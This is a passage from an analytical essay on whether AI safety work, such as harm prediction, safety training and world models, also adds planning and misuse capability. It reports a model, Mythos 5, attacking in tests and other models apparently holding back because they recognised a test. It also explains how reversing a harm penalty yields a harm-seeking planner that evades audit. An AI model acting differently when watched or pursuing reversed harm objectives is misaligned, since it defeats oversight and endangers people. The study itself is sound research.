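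The two organisations also differ on the cause. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better alignment training may have contributed, whereas UK AISI cannot rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised a test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of the 100-challenge runs, while the newer Anthropic models did so far more often. If this explains their caution, better knowledge of the situation did lead to restraint, but the models held back because they recognised that somebody was probably checking their behaviour, which would not protect anyone when nobody was checking.

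One Anthropic result separates the effect of training from other differences between models. When Anthropic added more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning, biased reasoning decreased on a test that was not part of the training. This is perhaps the closest research on frontier models comes to supporting claim (c), that training under a constraint makes a given world model more accurate. A model that stops explaining away signs of a real network has a more accurate view of its current state. But the test measures how fairly a model weighs evidence, and a model could improve at that without getting better at predicting the effects of its actions.

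The comparisons between answers and actions have the same limitation. They show whether a model would call an attack harmful, but not how accurately it could predict who would install the code or what would happen to them. So the incidents can't establish whether Mythos 5 had a richer or poorer world model than the models that held back.

### What safety training does to reasoning scores

If learning to avoid harm gave a language model a better understanding of consequences, some benefit might appear in its general reasoning. Researchers more often report a loss, known as the safety tax. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the change as

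$$\Delta_r=J_r(\theta)-J_r(\theta_0)$$

where $J_r$ is reasoning performance, and $\theta_0$ and $\theta$ are the model's parameters before and after safety training. A negative value is a tax.

*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured this in three models with 32 billion parameters. Other developers had made all three by training the same ordinary language model to reason at length. The researchers trained each one further on 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. One data set, DirectRefusal, had the same short thought before every refusal, while the other, SafeChain, had long chains of reasoning.

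Each cell below shows accuracy on GPQA, a set of very difficult multiple-choice questions, followed by the percentage of 1,000 harmful requests that received a harmful answer.

| Stage | s1.1-32B | DeepSeek32B | LIMO32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 40.4 / 16.7 | 40.4 / 16.7 | 40.4 / 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 58.6 / 60.4 | 55.6 / 50.7 | 49.5 / 29.5 |
| Then DirectRefusal | 35.4 / 0.8 | 40.4 / 6.3 | 34.8 / 1.2 |
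| Then SafeChain | 51.5 / 30.8 | 54.5 / 42.1 | 41.4 / 30.5 |

The average score of s1.1-32B across GPQA and two mathematics benchmarks fell from 63.4 to 32.5 with DirectRefusal and to 56.3 with SafeChain. The researchers conclude that a trade-off between reasoning and safety seems unavoidable when developers train for one after the other.

The results for individual models are less consistent. LIMO32B lost eight points on GPQA with SafeChain and became no safer. DeepSeek32B lost only one point with the same data. Huang and colleagues suggest that this was because SafeChain's examples came from a related DeepSeek model and so resembled DeepSeek32B's existing reasoning. If so, part of the accuracy loss comes from unfamiliar examples rather than from safety itself.

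DirectRefusal may also have taught the models to stop thinking early. On one mathematics benchmark, it lowered s1.1-32B's score from 91.6 to 48.8, well below the ordinary model's 65.2. The model probably learned to think briefly, since a thousand refusals seem unlikely to have erased that much mathematics. Training another copy on 1,000 harmless questions with equally short thoughts would help test this explanation.

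Other studies have found smaller losses, and sometimes gains. *SafeChain* reported that its data improved reasoning on some benchmarks, but Huang and colleagues could not reproduce this. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes methods that reduce the loss, such as merging models, but notes that a slight loss remains. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) mentions a method that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning during safety training. *SAVeR²* aims to avoid any loss by selecting examples of moderate difficulty and rewarding answers that a program can check.

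Commercial training differs from that of Huang and colleagues, who used only safety data in the second stage. DeepSeek's report on its R1 model describes a second stage that also aims to refine reasoning. Training for both at once can hide a loss of reasoning ability from safety training, because gains from the reasoning training may offset it.

Even a precise measurement of the tax would provide little evidence about claim (c), because none of the three benchmarks tests whether a model can predict what a command will do to a server or how a person will react to a threat. A model could lose 30 points in mathematics and still predict such things as well as before, or its score could stay the same while its predictions of harm improved.

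### Learning about harm from text

A likely reason safety training adds so little is that the model already knows most of what it needs. Before safety training, it learns to predict text in a stage called pretraining. At each position, the model's loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next.

Suppose an article describes an employee who deleted a company's old logs, then continues, "When the auditors arrived, they could not". A model that has learned what logs are for can give the next word, "trace", a higher probability than one that has learned only grammar. If the probability rises from 1% to 20%, the loss at that word falls from 4.6 to 1.6. Over many articles, training rewards the model for learning what follows from deleting logs, mixing chemicals or braking on ice, even without a safety constraint.

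Language models can also learn about danger from written accounts of accidents that happened to people, whereas cautious robots learn little about danger because they avoid it. Many of the best accounts, such as crash investigations and product warnings, were written to prevent more accidents. Human concern for safety may therefore have improved the model's knowledge long before its developers tried to make it safe.

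On this view, safety training mainly changes how a model uses its knowledge. The small amount of training needed is some evidence for this. Training s1.1-32B on the 1,000 examples in DirectRefusal took ten minutes on eight processors, yet it cut the model's rate of harmful answers to requests it had not seen from 60.4% to 0.8%. The examples give short, fixed thoughts followed by refusals, which can hardly have taught the model much about the consequences of crime. The researchers did not measure refusals of harmless requests, so the model might have learned to refuse too often. But it still solved nearly half of the problems on one mathematics benchmark, so it was not refusing everything.

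Reasoning training made all three models better at GPQA but also more willing to give harmful answers, and the model whose accuracy rose most also had the largest rise in harmful answers. The models presumably still knew that the requests were dangerous. Some developers work from the same assumption. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* describes R1-ACT as a data set that "explicitly activates safety knowledge", which makes sense only if the model already has that knowledge.

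Removing material before pretraining provides more direct evidence. In October 2026, UK AISI reported that filtering the pretraining data of protein models was an effective and selective safeguard, which implies that the dangerous ability had come from pretraining. It also found that the safeguard might not survive fine-tuning, so later training may restore at least some of that ability. However, protein models learn from biological data rather than ordinary prose, so they may be a poor guide to how language models learn about consequences.

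Pretraining on public text also leaves gaps, such as what a particular command will do on one company's server, which an agent may have to learn by acting. SafeMCP's guardrail, for example, worked less well without its training on consequences. For specialised tools, safety training might therefore still add knowledge as well as restraint.

To test this directly, researchers could show a language model descriptions of harmful and harmless actions and score its predictions against what really happened. They would test the model before and after safety training, and also test a copy trained on the same number of unrelated examples. They would have to phrase the questions carefully, because a safety-trained model might refuse to describe a harmful outcome that it could predict. If the safety-trained model held back far more often but predicted harm no better than the other copy, the training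 would have changed how it used its knowledge without changing its world model. No published study appears to have made this comparison.

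## From a better world model to stronger planning and misuse

Even if safety work gives an agent a better world model, the argument still depends on claim (d), that the better model makes the agent a better planner for harmful goals as well as helpful ones. In theory, one accurate model is enough to work out a good policy for any objective. Experiments with language-model agents mostly support the claim, as long as something makes the agents use their predictions.

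### One model for any objective

Suppose a delivery robot knows the probability $P_{ss'}(a)$ of every next state $s'$ after every action $a$. It can find the best policy by working backwards from the end of the trip. The value of being in state $s$ with $h$ steps left is

$$V_h(s)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P_{ss'}(a)\,V_{h-1}(s')\Big]$$

where $r$ is the reward and $V_0$ is zero. In each state, the robot takes the action that gives the maximum. The world model supplies the probabilities and the operator supplies the reward, so a new job requires a new $r$ and another run of the calculation, but no new experience. If $r$ rewards delivering lunch, the result is a delivery policy. If it rewards staying within ten metres of a particular woman, the result is a stalking policy.

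An agent can even collect the experience before anyone has chosen a reward. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves that after enough exploration, an agent can compute nearly optimal policies for any number of reward functions. The exploration needed grows with the square of the number of states and in proportion to the number of actions. Researchers wanted this because people often write rewards by hand and may have to try several, as *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) notes, and because robots face many tasks in the same world, as *A Sharp Analysis of Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (2020) points out.

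A slightly inaccurate model can still be good enough for planning. Suppose that at each step it puts at most 0.1% of the probability on the wrong next states. Over a 20-step trip, these errors can change its estimate of any policy's chance of success by at most 2 percentage points. The policy with the highest estimated chance is therefore within 4 points of the best possible one. This calculation doesn't depend on the goal, so the same guarantee holds whether the agent is planning a delivery or an ambush.

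But the guarantee requires the model to be accurate for every action in every state, which safety work is unlikely to achieve. For example, a cautious robot's model may be wrong about crowds, and a planner may exploit those errors.

Knowledge about values is a poor substitute for knowledge of the dynamics. *Reward-Free Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2021) shows that when an environment's dynamics have a simple linear structure, the exploration needed to prepare for any reward grows only polynomially with the length of the task. The paper also recounts a proof that this exploration grows exponentially if the values of the best actions have the simple structure instead.

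### Agents trained to predict

The broadest test with language-model agents comes from *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team. The team used reinforcement learning to train a language model to predict an environment's response to an agent's action, such as the output of a terminal command. During training, the model chose no actions and used no tools. The team then ran it as an agent on seven benchmarks without further tuning.

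| Benchmark | Type of task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Command-line work | 33.3 | 39.6 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software | 64.5 | 67.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Fixing software, harder | 42.2 | 47.4 |
| WideSearch | Collecting facts from the web | 33.4 | 46.2 |
| Claw-Eval | Digital office workflows | 53.6 | 64.9 |
| QwenClawBench | Digital office workflows | 39.8 | 49.4 |
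| BFCL v4 | Calling software functions | 62.3 | 71.3 |

The prediction training did not include the kinds of task in the last three benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench, the share of predictions in the model's working notes that came true rose from 69.9% to 78.3%.

One task shows how a better prediction can help. A mail server kept rejecting a message. Before the training, the model assumed that the server chose a delivery route before checking the recipient, so it kept changing the routes until time ran out. After the training, it correctly predicted that the server would check the recipient first and fixed the recipient list.

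The Qwen team attributes the gains to better prediction, but comparing one model before and after training cannot establish that. Predicting terminal output also exercises reasoning and the handling of long texts, so equally long training on something else might have helped too.

Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, ran a better-controlled comparison. They trained pairs of agents on the same terminal tasks, with the same reward for passing a test at the end. One agent in each pair also had to predict the terminal's response to its own commands, which added a term to its loss:

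$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{task}}+0.05\,\mathcal L_{\text{prediction}}$$

A 14-billion-parameter model solved 4.3% of TerminalBench-2.0 tasks before training, 5.2% after task training alone and 10.8% after training with the prediction term. The figures for an 8-billion-parameter model were 1.6%, 2.7% and 5.2%.

The researchers then measured how well each agent predicted terminal output in 2,168 runs recorded from a stronger model. On tasks like those in training, the prediction term cut the larger model's average loss per token from 0.24 to 0.07. Task training alone barely changed the loss, even though it made the agents more successful.

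That result also bears on claim (c). The task reward, a single number given at the end of a run, improved the agents' behaviour without noticeably improving their world models. A safety penalty is usually a single number too, so it may well have the same effect unless designers add a prediction target, such as the violation loss in latent shielding.

The prediction term helped less on TerminalBench-2.0 for a third agent, which had already learned from about 15,000 expert demonstrations. Its score rose only from 7.6% to 7.9%, though it still gained nearly ten points on tasks like those in training. Weighting prediction too heavily was harmful. With a weight of 0.2 instead of 0.05, some agents ended up producing terminal output that was easy to predict but useless.

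Shrivastava and colleagues also continued training one agent on prediction alone, with no reward. Its success rate rose by 10 points on one set of unfamiliar tasks and by 5.2 on another, but fell by 3.9 on a third. These are the best results from each run, so the typical effect was probably less favourable.

The quality of a separate world model can also matter. In another of the Qwen team's experiments, agents practised office workflows inside a simulator. Their score on QwenClawBench stayed at about 48 when the simulator was a general-purpose language model, but rose to 55 when it was Qwen-AgentWorld, which was trained specifically to predict environments. On a benchmark of multi-step software tasks, however, practice inside Qwen-AgentWorld lowered the score from 32.4 to 31.5. The score improved, to 36.1, only when the researchers gave the simulator detailed instructions about the software's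 hidden state and the obstacles to include.

### A safety check that improved performance

The researchers in the experiments above wanted more capable agents, whereas Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, used a world model to prevent irreversible mistakes. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, an agent has to find a product that meets a customer's requirements, and the session ends as soon as the agent pays. The researchers trained a separate language model on 70,000 recorded sessions to predict the shop's responses. Before paying, the agent simulated the purchase with this model and kept shopping unless the model predicted success.

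With at most two checks per session, all seven agents did better. GPT-4o's success rate rose from 29.4% to 32.4%, GPT-4-turbo's from 17.7% to 33.3%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 61% to 62%. More checks did not always help; GPT-4-turbo's rate fell to 25.6% with up to 50.

Here, the gain in safety was also a gain in capability, because an agent that avoids buying the wrong shoes has another chance to buy the right ones. The agents themselves did not learn anything. This result supports the route from claim (b) to claim (d) that does not depend on claim (c).

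The world models in *From Word to World* were less reliable for agents unlike GPT-4o, which had supplied the training data. In a simulated science laboratory, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini plan its actions inside the world model, then replayed those actions in the laboratory. The replayed actions succeeded 49% as often as GPT-4o-mini's ordinary attempts in the laboratory. When the researchers trained the model on the same number of runs from four different agents, this figure rose to 81%. A model trained only on a careful agent's behaviour might likewise give wrong predictions to somebody using it to plan something reckless.

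### Agents that misuse an accurate model

In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave agents a perfect world model and found little benefit. They tested nine vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, in four settings that included a box-pushing puzzle and a simulated robot arm. Each agent could try an action in an exact copy of the environment before taking it for real. With the copy, the average success rate fell for six models, stayed the same for one, and rose by only one or two percentage points for the other two.

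Many agents seldom used the copy, which was part of the problem. GPT-5 used it in only 21% of tasks. But Llama 4 Maverick used it in almost every task, and its average success fell from 35% to 27%, the largest drop of any agent. After running a simulation, agents often planned again and again without making progress. Performance fell further when simulation was compulsory.

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may make better use of a simulator. GPT-5's success rate already rose with the copy, from 77% to 89% at crossing a frozen lake and from 6% to 14% in the box-pushing puzzle.

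The shopping experiment probably worked better because it left the agent little to decide. The check happened at one irreversible step, and a fixed rule determined what to do with the answer. Qian and colleagues' agents had to decide when to simulate, which actions to try and how to interpret the results. Shrivastava and colleagues avoided this difficulty by training the agent itself to predict. Whether a better world model improves planning therefore depends on how designers connect it to the agent's decisions. Even a strict connection can make performance worse. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, binding forecasts lowered office-work completion for three of the four agents.

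### Reversing the sign

A planner that can predict harm well enough to avoid it can also seek it out. Suppose a delivery robot can reach a customer by three routes. Its world model predicts how long each route takes and how often the robot will hit somebody there. All the figures in this example are invented. The robot chooses the route with the highest score:

$$\text{score}=-\,\text{minutes}-\lambda\times\text{collisions per 100 trips}$$

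| Route | Minutes | Collisions per 100 trips | Score, $\lambda=1$ | Score, $\lambda=0$ | Score, $\lambda=-1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back lane | 14 | 1 | **−15** | −14 | −13 |
| High street | 10 | 6 | −16 | **−10** | −4 |
| Market | 13 | 20 | −33 | −13 | **7** |

The robot makes the same predictions whether $\lambda$ is 1, 0 or −1, but it chooses different routes. At 1, it takes the quiet back lane. At 0, it ignores collisions and takes the fastest route. At −1, it goes through the market, which is three minutes slower than the high street, because it will hit more people there.

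Better predictions make the robot more effective both at avoiding collisions and at causing them. If a cruder model predicted nine collisions per 100 trips on every route, the robot would take the high street whatever the value of $\lambda$ and would actually cause six. With the accurate model, a cautious robot causes one and a hostile robot causes 20.

An agent with a harm-penalised utility is rewarded for harm if $\lambda$ is negative. Richens, Beard and Thompson call such an agent harm seeking, meaning it will give up some expected utility to cause more harm. Li, Wu and Shi define the corresponding weight in their objective as positive, but the algorithm they use would run just as well on data with the sign reversed.

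A causal model could also help a harm-seeking agent avoid detection. In the fatal disease example, 80% of patients survive with either treatment. With $\lambda$ at −1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.9, so the agent picks treatment 2, which kills people who would otherwise have lived. An auditor who compared only survival rates would notice nothing wrong.

Making this change requires control of the planner's objective. An ordinary customer of a hosted service does not have that control, but anyone who stole the software or downloaded it from a public source would.

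### What carries over to another goal

The dynamics model is the most reusable part of a safe agent. For example, how far a robot slides on wet stone does not depend on why it is braking. Causal structure is also reusable, because it helps a planner predict the effect of deliberately changing one thing. An agent that knows deleting old logs prevents auditors from tracing changes to the accounts can use this knowledge to protect the audit or to obstruct it.

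Knowledge of which states are dangerous can also transfer to new tasks. Mani and colleagues' network, which estimates how close an agent is to harm, helped with a task other than the one it was trained on. A hostile planner could use the same estimates to choose which harmful states to aim for, though it would still need a way to reach them.

A bare list of forbidden actions contributes much less to planning and misuse than a better world model does. A robot ordered never to enter the market learns nothing about the market from that order. Removing the order only restores the robot's previous abilities, though a person who reads the list may get ideas for misuse.

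A cost critic is harder to classify, because its estimates assume the agent will keep following its usual policy. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a careful robot hits two people per 100 trips through an alley because it slows down there, so the critic gives the alley a low cost. A robot that accelerated at pedestrians might hit 60, but the critic has no data on such behaviour. Reversing the sign of the critic's estimates would therefore produce a fairly ineffective attacker, at least until it retrained the critic.

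Many systems combine parts that could be reused for harm with parts that could not. SafePred, the guardrail by Chen and colleagues, extracts its safety rules from written documents and forecasts risks in a separate step. Someone who controlled the software could discard the rules, keep the forecaster and choose the actions with the highest predicted risk. Chen and colleagues designed SafePred for agents without malicious intent, so this misuse is outside their threat model.

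Developers of other predictive systems acknowledge the same problem. *The DAWN of World-Action Interactive Models* (2026), which presents a world model for driving, lists safer planning among the benefits and aggressive navigation and surveillance among the possible misuses. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026) makes a similar point about simulated populations of language-model agents, which a government could use to test a policy's side effects in advance or to work out how best to manipulate its citizens.

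### When the same force helps and harms

If the same knowledge serves helpful and harmful goals, a safeguard that restricts its use may block both. *On the Dual-Use Dilemma in Physical Reasoning and Force* (Xie, Rice and Correll, 2025) tested this with three vision-language models that plan forceful movements for a robot arm. Three requests were helpful (setting a dislocated wrist, making a surgical incision and massaging a neck), and three were violent requests involving the same body parts. The safeguard was an added instruction based on Asimov's first law of robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human or to let one come to harm through inaction.

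The safeguard cut the share of violent requests that produced a forceful plan from 53% to 19%, but it also cut the share for helpful requests from 50% to 38%. In a second test, on how hard a robot should grip a person's wrist or neck, it reduced harmful responses from 67% to 1.7% and helpful ones from 91% to 45%.

The models behind these averages differed widely. In the gripping test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from answering 73% of helpful requests to answering none. GPT-4.1 Mini still answered all of them, while its harmful responses fell from 100% to at most about 5%. This safeguard can therefore reduce harmful responses without making a model less helpful.

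Xie and colleagues counted a plan as helpful if it used enough force. They did not check whether the movement would have worked, and no robot carried out the plans. A model that applied strong force to a dislocated wrist in the wrong direction would have counted as helpful. The safeguard also did not add to the models' knowledge of wrists, so the experiment shows how hard it is to restrict a dual-use ability, not whether safety work creates one.

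Xie and colleagues call for methods that improve physical reasoning and prevent harm without hindering useful work. They reject the conclusion that robots should learn without safeguards.

### How much safety work adds

Safety work probably adds little risk through better general planning, because developers already have strong reasons to improve their agents' predictions. The Qwen team collected more than 10 million interaction records to make agents more capable, while Chen and colleagues fine-tuned their small safety forecaster on about 1,400 responses. Records and responses are different units, but the first dataset is still far larger. Richens and colleagues also proved that any agent competent at enough multi-step goals must have a world model, whatever its safety constraints.

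Shrivastava and colleagues' results complicate this argument. Task training alone barely improved their agents' predictions, so a developer who added prediction training for safety reasons might gain a good deal of capability that task training would not have provided. But their method needs no extra data and almost no extra computation, so developers who care only about performance have good reason to adopt it too. Safety work might produce the gain sooner but make little difference in the long run.

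A developer who wants fast deliveries has some reason to model pedestrians, but little reason to learn exactly which movements injure them. Safety researchers deliberately collect such information, as Qu and colleagues did when they added millions of steps of driving in which pedestrians stepped into a car's path. This knowledge of danger might hardly change an agent's score on a general planning benchmark and still be the part of its model most useful to an attacker.

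How useful a forecast is to an attacker depends on what the attacker could find out in other ways. Anybody can see that a market is crowded, so the robot's collision forecasts would give a hostile operator little help in choosing a route. It is much harder to discover which harmless-looking command would ruin a company's backups a month later, so a forecaster that could predict this would be more useful to an attacker.

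## How AI developers should account for the trade-off

A developer who makes an agent better at predicting harm may also make it more useful to an attacker. Some researchers think safety work should add as little capability as possible. Others are less concerned, because they think companies would build the same capability anyway, and a third group wants to base safety on a powerful world model. Developers can run experiments to find out how much capability a particular safety measure adds, which would help them decide whether it is worth using.

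### Keeping capability gains small

A capability externality is a gain in general capability that comes as a side effect of safety work. *Safety and General Capabilities*, a page from an AI safety textbook, advises researchers to watch for such gains and to practise differential technological development, which means advancing safety features faster than dangerous ones. By this standard, a method that prevents accidents only by making an agent better at everything is not much of a safety advance.

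Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, had argued that safety research should make AI safer than it would become through capability gains alone. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which he later co-wrote, tested whether common safety benchmarks meet that standard. The researchers combined the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability into one capability score. They then measured how closely the models' ranking by capability matched their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means that more capable models always score as safer, and −100% means that they always score as less safe.

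| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| GPQA | Answering very difficult science questions | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
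| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the benchmarks largely tracked general capability, so a developer could improve those scores by training a larger model. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting such improvements as progress on safety. The correlations with capability come from models available in 2024 and may be different for newer ones. The GPQA paper suggested using the benchmark to study how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Researchers now commonly use it to test reasoning, as Huang, Hu and colleagues did when they measured the safety tax.

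The ethics results suggest that tests of what a model knows track capability more closely than tests of what it tends to do, although Ren and colleagues warn against assuming this without measuring it. A test of how well an agent predicts harm would probably be a knowledge test. Mythos 5 might do well on such a test, since it could often say that an attack would hurt a real person, but it still attacked.

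These correlations are measured across different models, so they do not show how much capability a particular safety method adds. A safety score can rise with capability across models even if the method used to improve that score leaves capability unchanged. To find out what a method adds, a developer has to train the same model with and without it.

### If companies will build world models anyway

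The opposing argument is that a safety team adds little by improving a world model if the company would soon have built an equally good one to make its products perform better. If the model will exist anyway, using it to prevent harm is a net gain.

This is a good reason to discount some, but not all, of the capability that safety work adds. If a dangerous capability arrives a year earlier, there is less time to prepare for it. The argument is also weaker for detailed knowledge of how people get hurt, because companies have less commercial reason to collect it.

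Safety work can also affect how widely companies deploy their products. A delivery robot that injures somebody every week is hard to insure and probably won't stay in use for long. If a guardrail prevents most of those injuries, the company may deploy thousands of robots, including in places where the guardrail works badly. The overall outcome could still be good, but comparing two robots in a laboratory would not show the effects of this wider deployment.

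### Proving that an agent is safe

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that dangerous AI systems come with quantitative safety guarantees, as aircraft and nuclear power plants do. A guaranteed safe system has a world model, a safety specification that defines acceptable outcomes, and a verifier that uses the model to check whether the agent meets the specification. The verifier might prove that a robot will never hit anyone, or put an upper limit on the probability that it will.

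The safety guarantee depends on the world model's accuracy. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each of $n$ steps, a policy that is safe according to the model is safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. With an error rate of 0.1% per step, the guarantee for 100 steps is only about 90%. Reducing the error rate to 0.01% raises the guarantee to about 99%, so a developer who wants strong guarantees has good reason to build a more accurate model.

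A model can be accurate without being precise. Because people's behaviour is hard to predict, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling a range of possible behaviours and having a verifier check the agent against all of them. Suppose a robot takes one second and 0.75 metres to stop, and its model assumes that a pedestrian could move up to two metres in any direction during that second. If nobody is within 2.75 metres, the robot can always stop before it reaches anyone. The model contains no information about where people are likely to go, so it would be of little use to a stalker.

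However, this robot would hardly move on a busy pavement. To deliver lunch there, it needs to consider a narrower range of possible human behaviours, which requires better predictions about people. At the extreme, Dalrymple and colleagues note that a highly accurate model of human behaviour would be a form of artificial general intelligence.

They also answer the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that an AI system can threaten humanity only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, so sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. If they are right, dual use is hard to avoid, because a model good enough to rule out a catastrophe may also be good enough to use in planning one.

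*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) presents a different objection. For any program that labels agents as safe or unsafe, its proof constructs an agent that runs the program on itself and then does the opposite of what the program predicts. But a verifier that approves only agents it can prove safe will reject this agent, which will then behave safely. That mistake loses a useful agent but harms nobody. The paper's response is that choosing which agents a checker can handle is "the same problem in a different coat". A verifier doesn't need to choose in advance, though, because it can reject any agent it fails to prove safe within a time limit.

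Engineers already write world models by hand for aircraft controllers and some parts of self-driving cars. For more open environments, the approach is still mostly at the research stage. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn a predictive model and a simpler, formally checkable version of it at the same time. It cites early successes with parts of this process, such as measuring how much accuracy the simpler version loses, but presents the complete system as a future goal.

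### A predictor without goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes separating the world model from the agent. Its Scientist AI would explain and predict events without pursuing goals. It could help human scientists, check the actions of other AI agents, or help researchers safely build more intelligent AI. The last use makes greater capability one of the proposal's aims rather than a side effect.

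*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the system's core, the Predictor, which estimates the probability that a statement is true. Its training data distinguish facts from claims. If a blog post says that a bridge is safe, the data record as fact only that somebody wrote this, and the Predictor has to infer whether the bridge is safe. Training rewards the Predictor for explaining a fixed set of data, never for what happens after people see its answers. This is meant to give it no incentive to change an answer to influence events.

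Separate software decides whether to release each answer. It asks the Predictor for the probability of a specified harm if the answer is released, $p$, and if it is withheld, $p_0$. It withholds the answer if

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}-\log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}>\alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is a threshold that the designers choose. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether a certain procedure would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that it would, and a 30% chance that releasing this answer would cause harm. If the chance of harm without an answer is 1%, the left side of the formula is about 3.7. With a threshold of 1, the software would release the answer only if the chance of harm stayed below about 2.7%.

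In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that training is unlikely to produce a Predictor that systematically hides danger. They group all possible Predictors by how well they fit the data. The probability of producing a dangerous one is at most the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, multiplied by the most that training could increase that share. As an invented example, if the share were one in a million and training could increase it a hundredfold, the probability would be at most one in 10,000. They argue that the real figures are small but do not measure them.

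LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded to build the system, concludes in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) that there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety". That may be true of the risk that the Predictor develops its own goals, but the safety argument explicitly excludes misuse by people and agents built on top of the Predictor. Anyone with a copy of the Predictor could remove the software around it and get the answer about the toxin. The whole purpose of this design is to produce an excellent world model, so nearly all of the system's capability has to count as a result of safety work.

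The Scientist AI is not yet available. The 2026 paper lists requirements for separating facts from claims in the training data but does not give a finished algorithm. In July, *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reported that LawZero had about 40 staff and that its immediate goal was a guardrail for existing models. Later that month, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources to help train and test the core components. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026).

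Even an excellent predictor would need other safeguards. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining the Scientist AI with independent verification and operational controls, because a correct warning helps only if something acts on it.

### Planning with guardrail costs

Yann LeCun's design keeps the world model inside the agent. The agent predicts the results of many possible action sequences and carries out the one with the lowest total penalty. Part of the penalty measures how far the predicted result is from the goal. The rest comes from guardrails, such as a very high penalty for touching a person. In a 2022 proposal, LeCun suggested building the most basic penalties into the system so that the agent could not change them by learning.

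In 2025, LeCun's group at Meta demonstrated the planning part with V-JEPA 2, a world model trained mainly on internet videos. It controlled a real robot arm by choosing actions whose predicted result came closest to a picture of the goal. Plans were scored only on that closeness, so the demonstration did not test guardrail costs.

In this design, the agent uses one world model for both its task and its safety constraints, so any improvement made for safety is immediately available for everything else the agent does. Only the penalties for harm make the planner avoid it, so anyone who could reverse their sign would have a planner that seeks harm.

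### What companies measure

AI companies test their models for dangerous capabilities, but their published frameworks focus mainly on the size of a capability rather than its source. Dalrymple and colleagues describe Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, introduced in 2023, which classify systems by the risk they pose. Level 3, for example, covers systems that make catastrophic misuse substantially more likely than tools such as search engines do. A model that reached this level because of safety research would be classified the same way as any other model that reached it.

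The frameworks in force in 2025 also included measures to keep safety training from hiding what a model could do. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for tests on models without safety mechanisms such as harmlessness training. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for testing a version of the model that almost never refused questions on safety grounds. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework described giving models additional software during testing to bring out their abilities. None of the three addressed how much of a capability safety work had caused.

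This kind of testing would detect an increase in the main model's dangerous capabilities, whatever caused it. It could miss an increase in a separate guardrail model, which may contain more information about certain dangers than the agent it monitors. Companies could fairly easily test their guardrail models too.

### An accounting procedure

To find out what a safety measure adds, a developer could take these steps:

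1. Train several copies of the agent with the safety measure and several without it, using the same amount of data and computing power.
2. Test every copy's predictions on the same held-out steps, with separate scores for safe and unsafe ones.
3. Count the harm each version causes per completed task, so that an agent cannot score well by standing still.
4. Remove the constraint from both versions and measure how often they reach unfamiliar goals.
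5. Reverse the cost in a secure simulator and measure how often they achieve harmful goals.

The table shows invented results for a delivery robot whose developer improved its general world model for safety reasons.

| Measure | Without safety work | With safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error, safe steps | 10 cm | 10 cm |
| Prediction error, unsafe steps | 40 cm | 24 cm |
| Collisions per 1,000 completed deliveries | 12 | 4 |
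| Planning score, constraint removed | 60% | 66% |
| Misuse score, cost reversed | 30% | 45% |

The developer can then calculate the safety gained per point of capability added:

$$\frac{\text{collisions without safety work}-\text{collisions with it}}{\text{capability with safety work}-\text{capability without it}}$$

The safety work prevents eight collisions and raises the planning score by six points and the misuse score by 15. That is 1.3 fewer collisions per planning point, but only 0.5 per misuse point. A developer who tested only general planning would miss most of the added risk, because the model improved mainly in its knowledge of danger.

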